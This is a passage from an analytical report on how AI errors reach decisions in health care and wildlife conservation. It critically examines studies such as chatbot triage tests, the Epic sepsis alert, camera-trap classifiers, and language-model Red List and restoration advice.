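The 52% figure attracted wide attention, but it represents 33 of 64 replies about only two illnesses. Of those 33 replies, 28 concerned asthma attacks and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. The tool missed no emergencies in another 128 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas. It seems to recognize obvious emergencies but to have trouble with patients who are stable now and may soon get worse.

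In those cases it often identified the danger and still advised waiting. It told one patient that the results were "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It treated asthma patients' ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the version of the case with test results showed signs of approaching respiratory failure.

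Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test was unlike ordinary use. Its prompt required a single-letter answer, told the tool to use only the information given, and ruled out clarifying questions. The researchers gave six leading models the basic version of each case and changed the wording and answer format. The results varied widely on the four emergency descriptions.

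| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 50% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 21% |

When cases were written in the patient's own style and answered in prose, every low rating was for an answer that advised seeing a doctor soon, often the same day, and going to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. AI judges had to place this advice in one of four categories, and they chose "within 24 to 48 hours." A physician who reviewed a sample considered most of the answers safe and did not agree that the asthma patients clearly needed an emergency department. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health endangers people. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they can't show that it is safe.

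About 60% of the models' prose answers made the decision depend on something the patient still had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. A physician might consider such conditional advice sound, but the Oxford participants often failed to act on the useful parts of what they were told. Testing conditional advice properly would require a second message from the patient, which neither study of urgency allowed.

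ChatGPT Health is meant to show a crisis notice to people at risk of suicide. In a scenario about a patient who had identified a suicide method, the notice appeared in all 16 replies when the message contained no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included them. Both versions required the same answer format, so the test results or the wording around them probably made the difference. Across the three highest-risk scenarios, the notice appeared in 16 of 96 replies.

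Other tools may err toward caution instead. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) concluded that OpenEvidence, a service for physicians, does so in its advice on how urgently patients need care (*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*).

### The bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. A blood test showed very high chloride but normal sodium, and a measure that compares the two was far below zero. The doctors consulted poison-control specialists and realized that the chloride reading was probably false, because large amounts of bromide, a chemically similar substance, can make the usual test read too high.

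Within a day, the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. As he improved, he explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had eaten sodium bromide bought online. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in the hospital.

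The poisoning and its cause are well established, but the evidence for ChatGPT's role is the man's own account. He said he had read there that bromide could replace chloride. His doctors never saw the conversation, and they thought the answer had probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

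If the man received a similar answer, it could have been correct as chemistry but dangerous as dietary advice. The model's error would then have been omitting a question and a warning, and omissions are the most common errors in NOHARM. The man also made a serious mistake by experimenting on himself for months without consulting a doctor. Nobody can say whether he would have found bromide without ChatGPT, since he was already looking for a way to avoid chloride. OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of service, which state that its products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and launched ChatGPT Health five months later.

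### The Epic sepsis alert

Unlike the man with bromide poisoning, who chose to consult a chatbot, patients in hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model had no choice about its use, and most presumably never knew that it was scoring them. The model's failure is also much better documented. In a 2021 evaluation, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and produced 843 correct alerts and 6,128 false ones.

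A 12% chance that an alert is right can be high enough to act on, since it is well above the 4.8% treatment threshold in the earlier sepsis example. But patients without an alert still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, which is also above the threshold. A doctor using that threshold should have treated both groups, so the alert would have made no difference.

Clinicians had already noticed many of the patients the model flagged. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 alerts. These figures come from one hospital system and one alert setting, so results could be better or worse at other hospitals. The study did not measure how many patients were harmed when the model failed to alert, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis without an alert.

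The model was inaccurate, and the problem became widespread because Epic sold it without independent evaluation and hospitals switched it on without first checking it against their own records, which they were well placed to do. The Michigan figures describe the version in use before 2022, when Epic overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis, and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

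### The nursing-home coverage lawsuit

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company overrode doctors and stopped paying for nursing-home care that patients still needed, based on estimates from nH Predict, a program that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital.

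UnitedHealth acknowledges using the program, but says it only helps staff plan a patient's care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules. In February 2025, a judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of more than 90%, because patients who appeal a denial win more than nine times out of ten. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, about 20 of every 10,000 denied patients would appeal and about 18 would win. Those 18 denials were probably wrong, but the appeals are almost no evidence about the other 9,980. People with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower. But sick and elderly people may also give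 up on strong cases, so the number of wrongful denials could still be very large.

If the allegations are true, most of the fault lies with the insurer. An accurate estimate of the average patient's recovery can still be wrong for someone who heals slowly. An insurer that treated the estimate as a limit on care would turn an ordinary prediction error into a denial and leave the patient with the burden of correcting it.

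### What cases leave out, and a field study in Kenya

Individual cases can show how harm happens, but not how common it is. Doctors published the bromide case because it was unusual. They would be unlikely to write up a patient whom a chatbot had sensibly sent to the emergency department. A patient who wrongly stayed home and recovered might never learn of the mistake. Nobody knows how many people belong in either group. A case also cannot show what would have happened without AI, because the patient might have used a search engine, asked a relative or done nothing.

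*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used an OpenAI model to review their notes during the visit and warn them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians examined a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

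The tool avoided two of the problems in the Oxford trial. A trained clinician described the patient's symptoms, so the model was less likely to miss something important, and it flagged concerns without the clinician having to ask the right question. Clinicians also recorded their own judgment before seeing the tool's feedback on it, which may have made them less likely to adopt its mistakes.

The evidence that the tool improved patients' health is weaker. A slightly smaller share of patients later reported not feeling better with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. The reviewing physicians worked from written records, so some of the improvement could reflect fuller notes. OpenAI staff helped conduct the study. The result also depends on how many errors clinicians make without help, so a hospital with more specialists and more time per patient might gain less.

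## How mistaken species identifications reach conservation decisions

A wrong species identification usually enters a data set with thousands of other identifications before anyone acts on it, whereas a wrong answer about a patient mostly affects that patient. Ecologists often summarize such data as occupancy, the share of surveyed sites where a species is present. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that official guidance for the Red List, the international register of threatened species, recognizes occupancy models as a tool for analyzing extinction risk. Ecologists have also used these models to monitor invasive species and choose areas for protection.

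### From a photograph to a decision

Cameras in Doñana National Park, in southwestern Spain, take three photographs whenever they sense something warm moving past. At night they use an infrared flash, and the images are black and white and often poor. Suppose a species classifier labels a night image of nothing but blurred grass "leporid", meaning a rabbit or hare. If the classifier's confidence is above a chosen cutoff, the label stays. Anyone who opened the photograph at this point could catch the mistake in seconds.

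Software then reduces each camera's photographs to a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every survey period in which the camera recorded the species. The false label turns a zero into a one, which looks the same as a one based on 50 clear pictures. An occupancy model uses the rows from all the cameras to estimate how much of the park the species occupies. It can also use location or habitat to map likely occupancy in places without cameras, so the false record can make rabbits seem more likely there. An ecologist might still notice that the camera recorded the species only once, but would have to check the photograph to find out why.

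Rabbits are the main prey of the endangered Iberian lynx, and disease has greatly reduced their numbers. A map that overestimates rabbit numbers could lead a park manager to conclude that the lynx has enough food and that work to restore rabbits can wait. The error would appear on the map only as a slightly darker patch of color. Ammar and Sharma warn that AI is bringing such results closer to decisions while ecologists still disagree about how to interpret them.

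### How small error rates add up

One false record would make little difference, but they accumulate. Suppose a species lives at 10 of 100 sites and the equipment always detects it there. On each of 20 visits to an empty site, the classifier has a 2% chance of reporting the species by mistake. For a camera or sound recorder, a "visit" is simply a fixed period such as a day. Then

chance of at least one false record at an empty site = 1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

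apparent occupancy = 10% + (90% × 33%) ≈ 40%

The species appears to live at four times as many sites as it does, because three-quarters of the sites where it was reported don't have it. Yet the classifier was wrong on only about 36 of 2,000 visits, so an ordinary accuracy test would score it at 98.2%.

More visits make this error worse. With 60 visits instead of 20, about 70% of the empty sites would gain a false record and apparent occupancy would reach 73%. More visits do reduce the error from missed animals, since a camera that misses a rabbit on Monday may photograph it on Thursday. Standard occupancy models correct for missed animals but assume every record is correct, so in the 20-visit example they would also estimate occupancy at about 40%.

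A higher confidence cutoff would remove some false records, but Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* that it also removes a growing number of true ones, and that no cutoff is sure to separate the two. To bring apparent occupancy within one percentage point of the truth, the cutoff would also have to reduce the chance of a false record from one visit in 50 to about one in 1,800.

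### Occupancy models that allow for false positives

Statisticians have developed occupancy models that expect some records to be wrong. The simplest, the Royle-Link model, has one probability of recording the species at an occupied site (p₁₁) and another at an empty site (p₁₀). Genuine records should recur at the same sites, while occasional mistakes should be scattered. If ψ is the share of sites that are occupied, a site with k records in n visits has

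odds of being occupied = ψ / (1 − ψ) × (p₁₁ / p₁₀)^k × ((1 − p₁₁) / (1 − p₁₀))^(n − k)

Suppose again that 10% of sites are occupied and that mistakes occur on 2% of visits to empty ones, but that the equipment records the species on only 30% of visits to occupied ones. The formula then gives these results for 20 visits:

| Visits with a record | Chance that the site is occupied |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
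| 2 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 96% |

A standard model would count all four sites as occupied, but this model gives almost no weight to a single record, because a species that was present would probably have been recorded more often.

The model has to estimate ψ and both detection probabilities from the records, but the records alone can't show which group of sites is occupied. The data in the first example would fit equally well if the species lived at 90% of sites and the equipment recorded it there on 2% of visits, while the classifier reported it by mistake on every visit to the other 10%. Ecologists can rule this out by assuming that records are more frequent where the species is present. They can also add records that an expert has checked. Some models treat the checked records as a second survey with no false positives. Others use them to estimate what confidence scores true and false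 records tend to get. In Haucke and colleagues' version, a high score makes it more likely that a recording contains the species but never counts as proof, and an expert's answer replaces the score.

Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on recordings of howler monkeys in Belize in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates from machine learning*. Extensive checking had confirmed the monkeys at 32 of 58 sites, or 55%. The Royle-Link model estimated 56% occupancy without verified data, but its error grew to as much as 45 percentage points when the confidence cutoff was very low. A model based on the raw scores estimated 72% without verified data and 53% when experts had checked the ten highest-scoring clips from each site. Another model estimated 91% without verified data and did not converge when the researchers added it.

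The simplest method did as well as any other. Experts checked ten high-scoring four-second clips per site, and the researchers put only the confirmed records into a standard occupancy model, which estimated 57% occupancy. When the experts checked ten random clips per site, the same model estimated 26%, because most of those clips had no monkeys in them. Howler monkeys are loud, and this classifier was good at recognizing them. For a quiet species or a poor classifier, experts might have to check far more clips to find one that contains the species.

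False-positive models also perform poorly when mistakes recur in the same places. Katsis and colleagues assumed that the false-positive rate was the same at every site, but a classifier that confuses two species will make most of its mistakes where the look-alike lives. If a look-alike living at a site triggered a false record on 30% of visits, the model in the table above would count that site as occupied. Ogawa and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their recordings from German farmland, where BirdNET, a widely used classifier of bird sounds, may have confused tree sparrows with house sparrows. Their false-positive model predicted tree sparrows poorly.

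In Ogawa and colleagues' simulations, the standard model's 95% ranges contained the true occupancy probability less than 5% of the time. Their own model's ranges contained it 84% to 94% of the time in three of four scenarios and 45% of the time in the fourth, but the model failed to converge in 10% to 30% of runs. On the real recordings, their model was no better than simpler models at predicting where human observers had found the birds.

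Experts also have to check more records when mistakes are clustered. In *Nocturnal at Noon?*, Meliane, Rita and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, estimating what times of day a species is active. BirdNET often confuses the calls of certain birds, such as the boreal owl and Wilson's snipe, which can make a species seem active at the wrong hours. In simulations where 30% of records were false, experts had to check at most 5% of the records if the mistakes were spread evenly through the day, but 15% to 20% if they were concentrated at night.

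### AI and volunteers in Doñana

Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, measured how such errors affect a real survey. They compared experts' labels for 51,588 images from 35 cameras in Doñana with those of online volunteers and two AI classifiers. EfficientNet was trained largely on images from the area, while DeepFaune is a general tool for European wildlife. They then fitted standard occupancy models to each set of labels from the first 30 days. The table gives the median estimate across the park.

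| Animals | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 98% | 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
| European badger | 76% | 83% | 54% | 69% |
| Rabbits and hares | 24% | 17% | 55% | 76% |

Deer were almost everywhere, so a false deer record could hardly make the estimate worse. Rabbits and hares appeared in only 439 of the images, fewer than 1%. If a classifier mislabeled 1% of the other images as rabbits or hares, it would produce about 511 false labels, more than the real ones. The same base-rate problem made most of IdentiFlight's "eagle" labels wrong at the California wind farm.

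The volunteers' labels were more precise, meaning they were more often right when they named an animal. The AI classifiers found a larger share of the images that showed badgers, but this didn't improve estimates of where badgers live. The team's simulations suggest why. Precision affected the accuracy of occupancy estimates more than 20 times as much as finding more of the animals did. A camera has many chances to photograph an animal it has missed, but one misidentified image is enough to record a detection for a whole survey period.

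The comparison was somewhat unfair to AI. Volunteers could label an image "unrecognisable", and the project left an image unclassified if 15 of them did not reach a majority. EfficientNet had no such option, and the researchers set DeepFaune's confidence cutoff to 25%, the lowest it allows. With a stricter cutoff, DeepFaune would probably have made fewer false rabbit detections, though it would also have missed more real rabbits. The volunteers were also much slower, taking 443 days to classify about 677,000 images that EfficientNet could have processed in 21 hours.

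### Rare species and the Colombian test

Rare species have low base rates, and classifiers also tend to recognize them less accurately because they were trained on fewer pictures of them. These two effects can bias a survey in opposite directions. A rare species among the classifier's labels can seem more widespread than it is, as rabbits and hares did in Doñana, if the classifier gives its name to images of other things. A rare species can also be missing from the results if the classifier always labels it as a more common relative.

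Small conservation groups have begun to use general-purpose language models to identify animals in photographs. In May 2026 the Colombian organization Sembrandopaz set up camera traps in two forest reserves and used ChatGPT to do a first sort of the images. One showed a small mammal that staff couldn't identify. They told ChatGPT that the animal was in Colombia and described its posture, triangular face and long, possibly banded tail. ChatGPT suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon that lives from southern Mexico to Panama but not in Colombia. An expert identified the animal as *Metachirus myosuros*, an opossum.

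In *Is conservation AI ready?*, Paez Salamanca (2026) describes this case and a much larger test. He gave GPT-5.2 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species that occur in Colombia, all from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers share and identify pictures of wildlife. The model named the exact species in 9.5% of them.

| Group (2,000 photographs each) | Exact species correct |
|---|---|
| Reptiles | 18.9% |
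| Mammals | 17.2% |
| Birds | 4.5% |
| Fishes | 4.0% |
| Amphibians | 2.6% |

GPT-5.2 labeled 83.6% of its answers medium confidence, 14.9% low and 1.5% high. At most 11% of the medium-confidence answers were correct, so the labels were almost no help in deciding which names to check. In a typical fish family, about 19% of the wrong answers named an animal that wasn't a fish.

These figures don't show how accurate GPT-5.2 would be in the field. The prompt required a family, genus and species for every photograph, even when the model was unsure, so it could not give a broader answer such as "some kind of catfish". The sample gave each of the five groups the same number of photographs and each genus within an order the same chance of selection, so obscure animals appeared far more often than they would in a typical set of wildlife photographs. The prompt also said that every animal had been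 seen in Colombia, but many of the photographs may have come from other countries.

For birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles, GPT-5.2 was more often right about species with more public photographs on iNaturalist. Among mammals, the odds of a correct answer roughly tripled with each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of photographs. Claude and Gemini showed a similar pattern. The study's estimates for the least photographed species are harder to believe. It puts accuracy for such mammals at 41%, but GPT-5.2 identified only 17.2% of the mammals overall and supposedly did better on well-photographed ones.

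GPT-5.2 also did worse on more recently described mammals and reptiles. When zoologists split one species into several, older photographs and websites often keep the old name. ChatGPT gave an outdated name to one of the reserves' animals, a porcupine that zoologists first described as a separate species in 2025. If a mistake like this gives a threatened species with a small range the name of a widespread one, a site's managers might see less reason to protect it.

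Checking the record against a list of Colombian mammals would have caught the supposed raccoon relative. The same check would not catch an animal misidentified as another Colombian species, and it could reject a genuine discovery outside a species' known range. Someone has to look at the photograph in those cases, and reviewers' time is best spent on records that would change a decision.

### When AI labels are good enough

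Daniel Thornton of Washington State University and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in 2026. They used SpeciesNet, Google's general species classifier, to label camera-trap images from Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, with no human review. They then compared occupancy models based on these labels with models based on experts' labels. The results agreed in roughly 85% to 90% of cases on measures such as where animals occur and which environmental factors affect them, according to Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026). Experts usually take six or seven months to label the images, while the automated process takes a few days. Google employees helped conduct the study, but an earlier test elsewhere also supports the finding. In *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap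 data labelled by a machine learning model*, automated labels gave occupancy estimates equivalent to experts' for three of four species.

Thornton's result doesn't depend on the classifier being right about every image. AcademicJobs' *WSU's AI Revolution*, a secondhand account, gives a misclassification rate of about 20%. It also describes steps that would remove many false records: the researchers discarded labels with low confidence, replaced some species names with less specific ones, excluded species that don't live in the area, and compared photographs taken in quick succession. They studied mammals weighing more than a kilogram and had more than 1,200 cameras. The Doñana researchers, by contrast, had data from 35 cameras and set the AI classifiers to name an animal in almost every image that seemed to contain one.

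How much misidentifications matter also depends on the question the survey has to answer. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) emphasizes that the AI-based models recovered many of the same relationships between species and their surroundings, such as elevation. Such relationships can remain detectable despite errors that ruin an estimate of total occupancy. Suppose half of the 100 sites in the earlier example are forest and half are farmland, and all ten occupied sites are in the forest. True occupancy would be 20% in forest and zero in farmland. With a 2% false-positive rate, apparent occupancy would be about 47% in forest and 33% in farmland. An ecologist would correctly conclude that the species prefers forest, but would also think it lives on a third of the farmland.

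In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images is impacted by training*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) similarly found that, in data from Kenya and Nepal, AI labels gave nearly the same number of species at each camera as experts' labels did. This held even when the researchers halved the training data or mislabeled 10% of it. But as the classifier became less accurate, occupancy estimates worsened most for less common and similar-looking species.

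AI labels without human review are therefore most reliable when the animals are common and distinctive, the system can decline to name a doubtful one, and the decision depends on broad habitat preferences. They are riskier when the decision depends on how widespread a rare species is or whether it lives at a particular site. Washington State Magazine reports that AI still has trouble with very rare and easily confused species. Agreement of 85% to 90% across many species gives little reassurance to an agency responsible for one of these, because that species may be among the exceptions. How sure an agency should be before acting on a label also depends on the decision. It could protect an empty site because of a false record of a threatened animal, or approve a road through an occupied site because the animal was missed.

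As with the Felixer, a classifier that works in one region can fail in another. The Quoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys* reports that a popular global platform was not very good at identifying Tasmanian species. Although SpeciesNet has 2,498 labels, an Australian group had to retrain it to recognize local animals such as the musky rat-kangaroo, according to Google Research's *Where wild things roam*.

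Replacing a classifier with a better one can make a species appear to decline when it has not. Suppose an agency surveys the same 100 sites every year and a software update cuts the false-positive rate from 2% to 1%. Apparent occupancy would fall from about 40% to 26%, so the species would seem to have lost a third of its sites although its distribution had not changed. The agency could avoid this mistake by running its old photographs through the new version, if it had kept them.

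## Language-model advice to conservationists

Conservationists can now ask a language model which actions have worked elsewhere, how threatened a species is, or how to restore a damaged site. They can check answers about actions or a species' status against scientific studies and official registers. A restoration plan is harder to check because so much depends on the site.

Most published uses are more modest than this. Mammides, Gu and colleagues reviewed 123 documents for *Emerging Applications of Large Language Models in Ecology and Conservation Science* and described researchers using models to extract data from papers, summarize literature, write code and translate studies. A person can check such output against the original text, and accuracy can be high. *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* reports that OpenAI's Codex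 retrieved data on Philippine land vertebrates with over 90% accuracy in less than a tenth of the time human reviewers needed.

Other uses come closer to advice. The Conversation's *AI in nature conservation* (2026), by conservation scientists in South Africa, mentions chatbots that read hundreds of publications to help decide which species are at risk, and chatbots that draft environmental impact assessments, which governments use when deciding whether to permit a development.

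### The Red List test

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains the Red List, whose categories run from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered to Extinct. A separate category, Data Deficient, covers species that nobody knows enough about to classify. Assessors choose a category by applying numerical criteria to the evidence. Under one criterion, a species is Vulnerable if its population has fallen by at least 30% in ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and Endangered if it has fallen by at least 50%.

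*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 21,955 species that IUCN had assessed in 2022 and 2023. The models received only each species' name.

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choose the species' classification from a list of options | 94.9% |
| Name the threats it faces (partial credit) | 46.4% |
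| Name the countries where it lives (partial credit) | 45.6% |
| Give its Red List category | 27.2% |

GPT-4.1 was the best model at assigning species to Red List categories, scoring 42.8%. Giving every species the most common category would have scored 32.2%, which is more than the models' average, although Uryu states that the models beat this baseline. The models scored 50.8% on mammals and 19.3% on plants, probably because people have written much more about individual mammal species.

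Uryu also reports that the models listed too many countries and threats. About 77% of the countries they named were wrong, and they added an average of 1.7 false threats per species. A manager who trusted such a list could spend money on a threat the species doesn't face.

The figures on threats can't all be right, though. The paper reports that 90.3% of answers included at least one real threat, but that on average only 4.2% of the threats in an answer were real. There were 12 kinds of threat to choose from, so an answer that named all 12 would still be 8% right if one of them was real. An answer with one real threat and 1.7 false ones would be about 37% right.

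The low score on Red List categories may include many refusals. The prompt told the models to answer "null" if they could not determine a species' status, and the scoring accepted only the correct category. Uryu counts 2,862 cases of confusion between Endangered and Vulnerable and says they make up 21.2% of all misclassifications, which implies a total of about 13,500. But a score of 27.2% on 109,755 answers means about 80,000 were not correct. If most of the other 66,000 were "null", the models declined to answer far more often than they gave a wrong category, which would be much less dangerous. Uryu did not publish the logs needed to check this.

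Uryu takes the gap between 94.9% and 27.2% as a sign that the way language models work lets them retrieve facts but limits their reasoning about conservation. The test can't support this conclusion because it gave the models no data to reason from. Without population figures, nobody can work out whether a decline was closer to 30% or 50%. The models could only recall the published category or guess, so their scores mostly measure memory. Uryu also gave them no web search and left out models that reason at length before answering. All five models tested are now more than a year old.

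A newer but much smaller test points the other way. People who want to become Red List assessors must score at least 75% on an exam. *Yes AI can pass the Red List Assessor Exam* (2025), a set of informal project notes, describes giving eight of these exams to Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent. Using the Claude Sonnet model and IUCN's guidelines, it passed all eight with an average of 86%. Without the guidelines, it averaged 59%. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, averaged 61%.

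Language models can therefore apply the Red List's rules fairly well when given the text. But the tester adjusted the prompt to improve the results, which may have tailored it to these exams. An exam also probably provides tidier evidence than an assessor would find for a little-known plant. Another post from the project, *Research Idea IUCN Red List AI to Accelerate Red List Assessments*, suggests a better test, using only assessments that IUCN published after a model's training data ended, so that the model can't have memorized the answers. Nobody appears to have published a large test of this kind.

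### What a wrong status could change

The danger is that someone will act on a language model's wrong answer about a species' official status without looking it up, even though anyone can. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya et al., 2026) states that the Red List informs a wide range of decisions, including those about the conservation of individual species.

Suppose a charity funds work only on species that are Vulnerable or worse. An Endangered species that a model calls Vulnerable still qualifies, but a Vulnerable species that it calls Near Threatened loses its chance of funding, even though both answers are wrong by one category. Uryu found that wrong categories were usually close to the right one, but as with the pathologists' estimates, a small error can still cross a threshold for action.

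Calling a Data Deficient species Least Concern could be worse, because it would present a lack of data as evidence that the species is safe. Uryu cites an estimate that 56% of Data Deficient species may be threatened. Users would be most tempted to rely on a model's opinion for species that IUCN has never assessed, which make up more than 98% of the estimated 8 million species on Earth. These species have no official category for the model to reproduce or the user to check.

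### Answers with and without an evidence database

Conservation Evidence is a database that summarizes studies of conservation actions, such as creating ponds for amphibians. In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval* (2025), Iyer, Christie and colleagues used it to test ten language models from 2024. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from the database's pages, and two researchers selected 45 that were clear and had one right answer. Six experts from the team that compiles the database answered these questions with the database open and averaged 94.8%.

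The ten models scored between 86.7% and 97.8% when they received pages from a well-designed search of the same database. Only the weakest did significantly worse than the experts. Each question was worth 2.2 percentage points, so the test was too small to show that the other nine were exactly as good as the experts. The models answered almost instantly once the search was done, whereas the experts took a median of 140 seconds per question.

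A language model working alone must answer from what it learned in training, which may be outdated or incomplete. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a chosen collection for relevant pages and adds them to the prompt with the user's question, so the model can take its answer from those pages.

Iyer and colleagues compared three kinds of search. A keyword search looks for the words in the question, so it can miss a page that uses different words for the same thing. A search by meaning converts each text into a list of numbers and looks for pages whose numbers are close to the question's. The hybrid search runs both, then another small model picks the best two pages from the combined results. The table shows how the strongest and weakest models did on a larger set of 1,867 questions that nobody had checked by hand.

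| What the model received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No pages | 69.8% | 62.6% |
| Pages from a keyword search | 83.2% | 73.9% |
| Pages from a search by meaning | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Pages from the hybrid search | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| The correct page | 95.3% | 90.4% |

The models scored above the 25% expected from guessing, so their answers reflected some knowledge of conservation. But when given no pages, even GPT-4o got three questions in ten wrong. The search method mattered about as much as the choice of model. The weakest model scored higher with the correct page than the strongest did with a keyword search.

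The hybrid search found the correct page for 83.2% of questions. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the correct page along with an irrelevant one, it scored 94.4%. If it also scored 94.4% when the hybrid search succeeded, it must have scored about 69% when the search failed, roughly the same as with no pages at all. A user who knows that a tool searches a trusted database could easily trust its answers equally whether or not the search had found the correct page.

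Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a conservationist needs. The researchers removed questions that asked only how effective an action was, which land managers often want to know. They also excluded every action that had no studies, about 1,640 of the 3,890 in the database. The correct answer about these actions is that nobody has tested them, and the experiment can't show whether a model would give that answer or a made-up benefit.

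Each question also concerned a single action, but managers usually have to compare several and judge whether a study from one country applies in another. A prose answer could overstate weak evidence, and a test with four answer options can't detect this. Iyer and colleagues expect models to do worse on such questions. They concluded that their results justify a tool that directs people to the right page of the database, but that general models used without such a tool would probably misinform decision-makers.

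### Restoration plans and tree planting

A model's restoration advice depends heavily on which places and people it has learned about. *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes how researchers at the agency and their colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 questions about ecological restoration. They asked each question 1,000 times in 2023, when the model was GPT-3.5, and analyzed all 30,000 answers.

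ChatGPT mentioned 145 countries, but two-thirds of the evidence it described came from the United States, Europe, Canada or Australia. Low- and lower-middle-income countries accounted for about 7%. Indigenous and community groups made up only 2% of its mentions of organizations. Of the experts it named, 68% were men and 66% worked in the United States. Of 150 experts checked, 57 had a wrong name or affiliation or did not work on restoration.

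These figures show whom ChatGPT mentioned, which may differ from the sources it learned from, which OpenAI doesn't disclose. Some of the imbalance also reflects who publishes research, so even an accurate list of the most-cited restoration scientists might include many Americans. But a list like that is a poor guide for someone working in central Africa. Almost a quarter of the 81 countries with official restoration commitments never appeared in the answers, and most of the missing ones were poorer.

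The advice itself was also biased. Trees accounted for almost 92% of ChatGPT's mentions of plant types, while savannahs and drylands each made up 0.3% of its mentions of ecosystems. It rarely discussed harm from restoration, and positive statements outnumbered negative ones by about 25 to 1. Danilo Urzedo, who led the study, told CSIRO that planting trees in places that are not naturally forest can degrade the soil and cause water shortages.

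The South African scientists writing in The Conversation warn that a chatbot might recommend planting trees without considering ecosystems such as Africa's savannah grasslands. They don't report a case in which someone followed such advice. The CSIRO study doesn't either, because its questions were about restoration in general. A model might give much better advice to a manager who described the site as savannah, and newer models may do so more reliably than GPT-3.5.

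The example is still useful because every sentence in the bad plan could be true of a forest. The plan might correctly explain that trees store carbon, protect soil and shelter wildlife. Only a reader who knew that the site should be mostly grass would find the mistake. The trees could also grow for years and look like a success before anyone noticed that grassland species were disappearing.

### How people check AI output on environmental tasks

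Two studies of environmental tasks give some idea of how well people outside medicine catch AI errors, but neither tested a language model's advice on managing a species or a site.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement above it such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to decide whether the statement was correct. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions from a company's suppliers, customers and other activities. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and planted errors like those language models had made in earlier work.

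| Planted error | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled or invented number | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The workers were good at spotting a number that didn't match the table, but most missed errors they could catch only by understanding the rules, even though the rules were on the screen. They also rejected correct answers when they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. In one table, only 21% of workers accepted the AI's correct figure, because seeing why it was right required knowing about two ways of measuring emissions from electricity.

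The study had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors came from trusting the AI. The clearest sign of overreliance comes from a survey that 1,230 of the workers had taken a week earlier. Those with a more favorable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Skeptical workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The study didn't assign these attitudes at random, so other differences between the two groups could explain the results.

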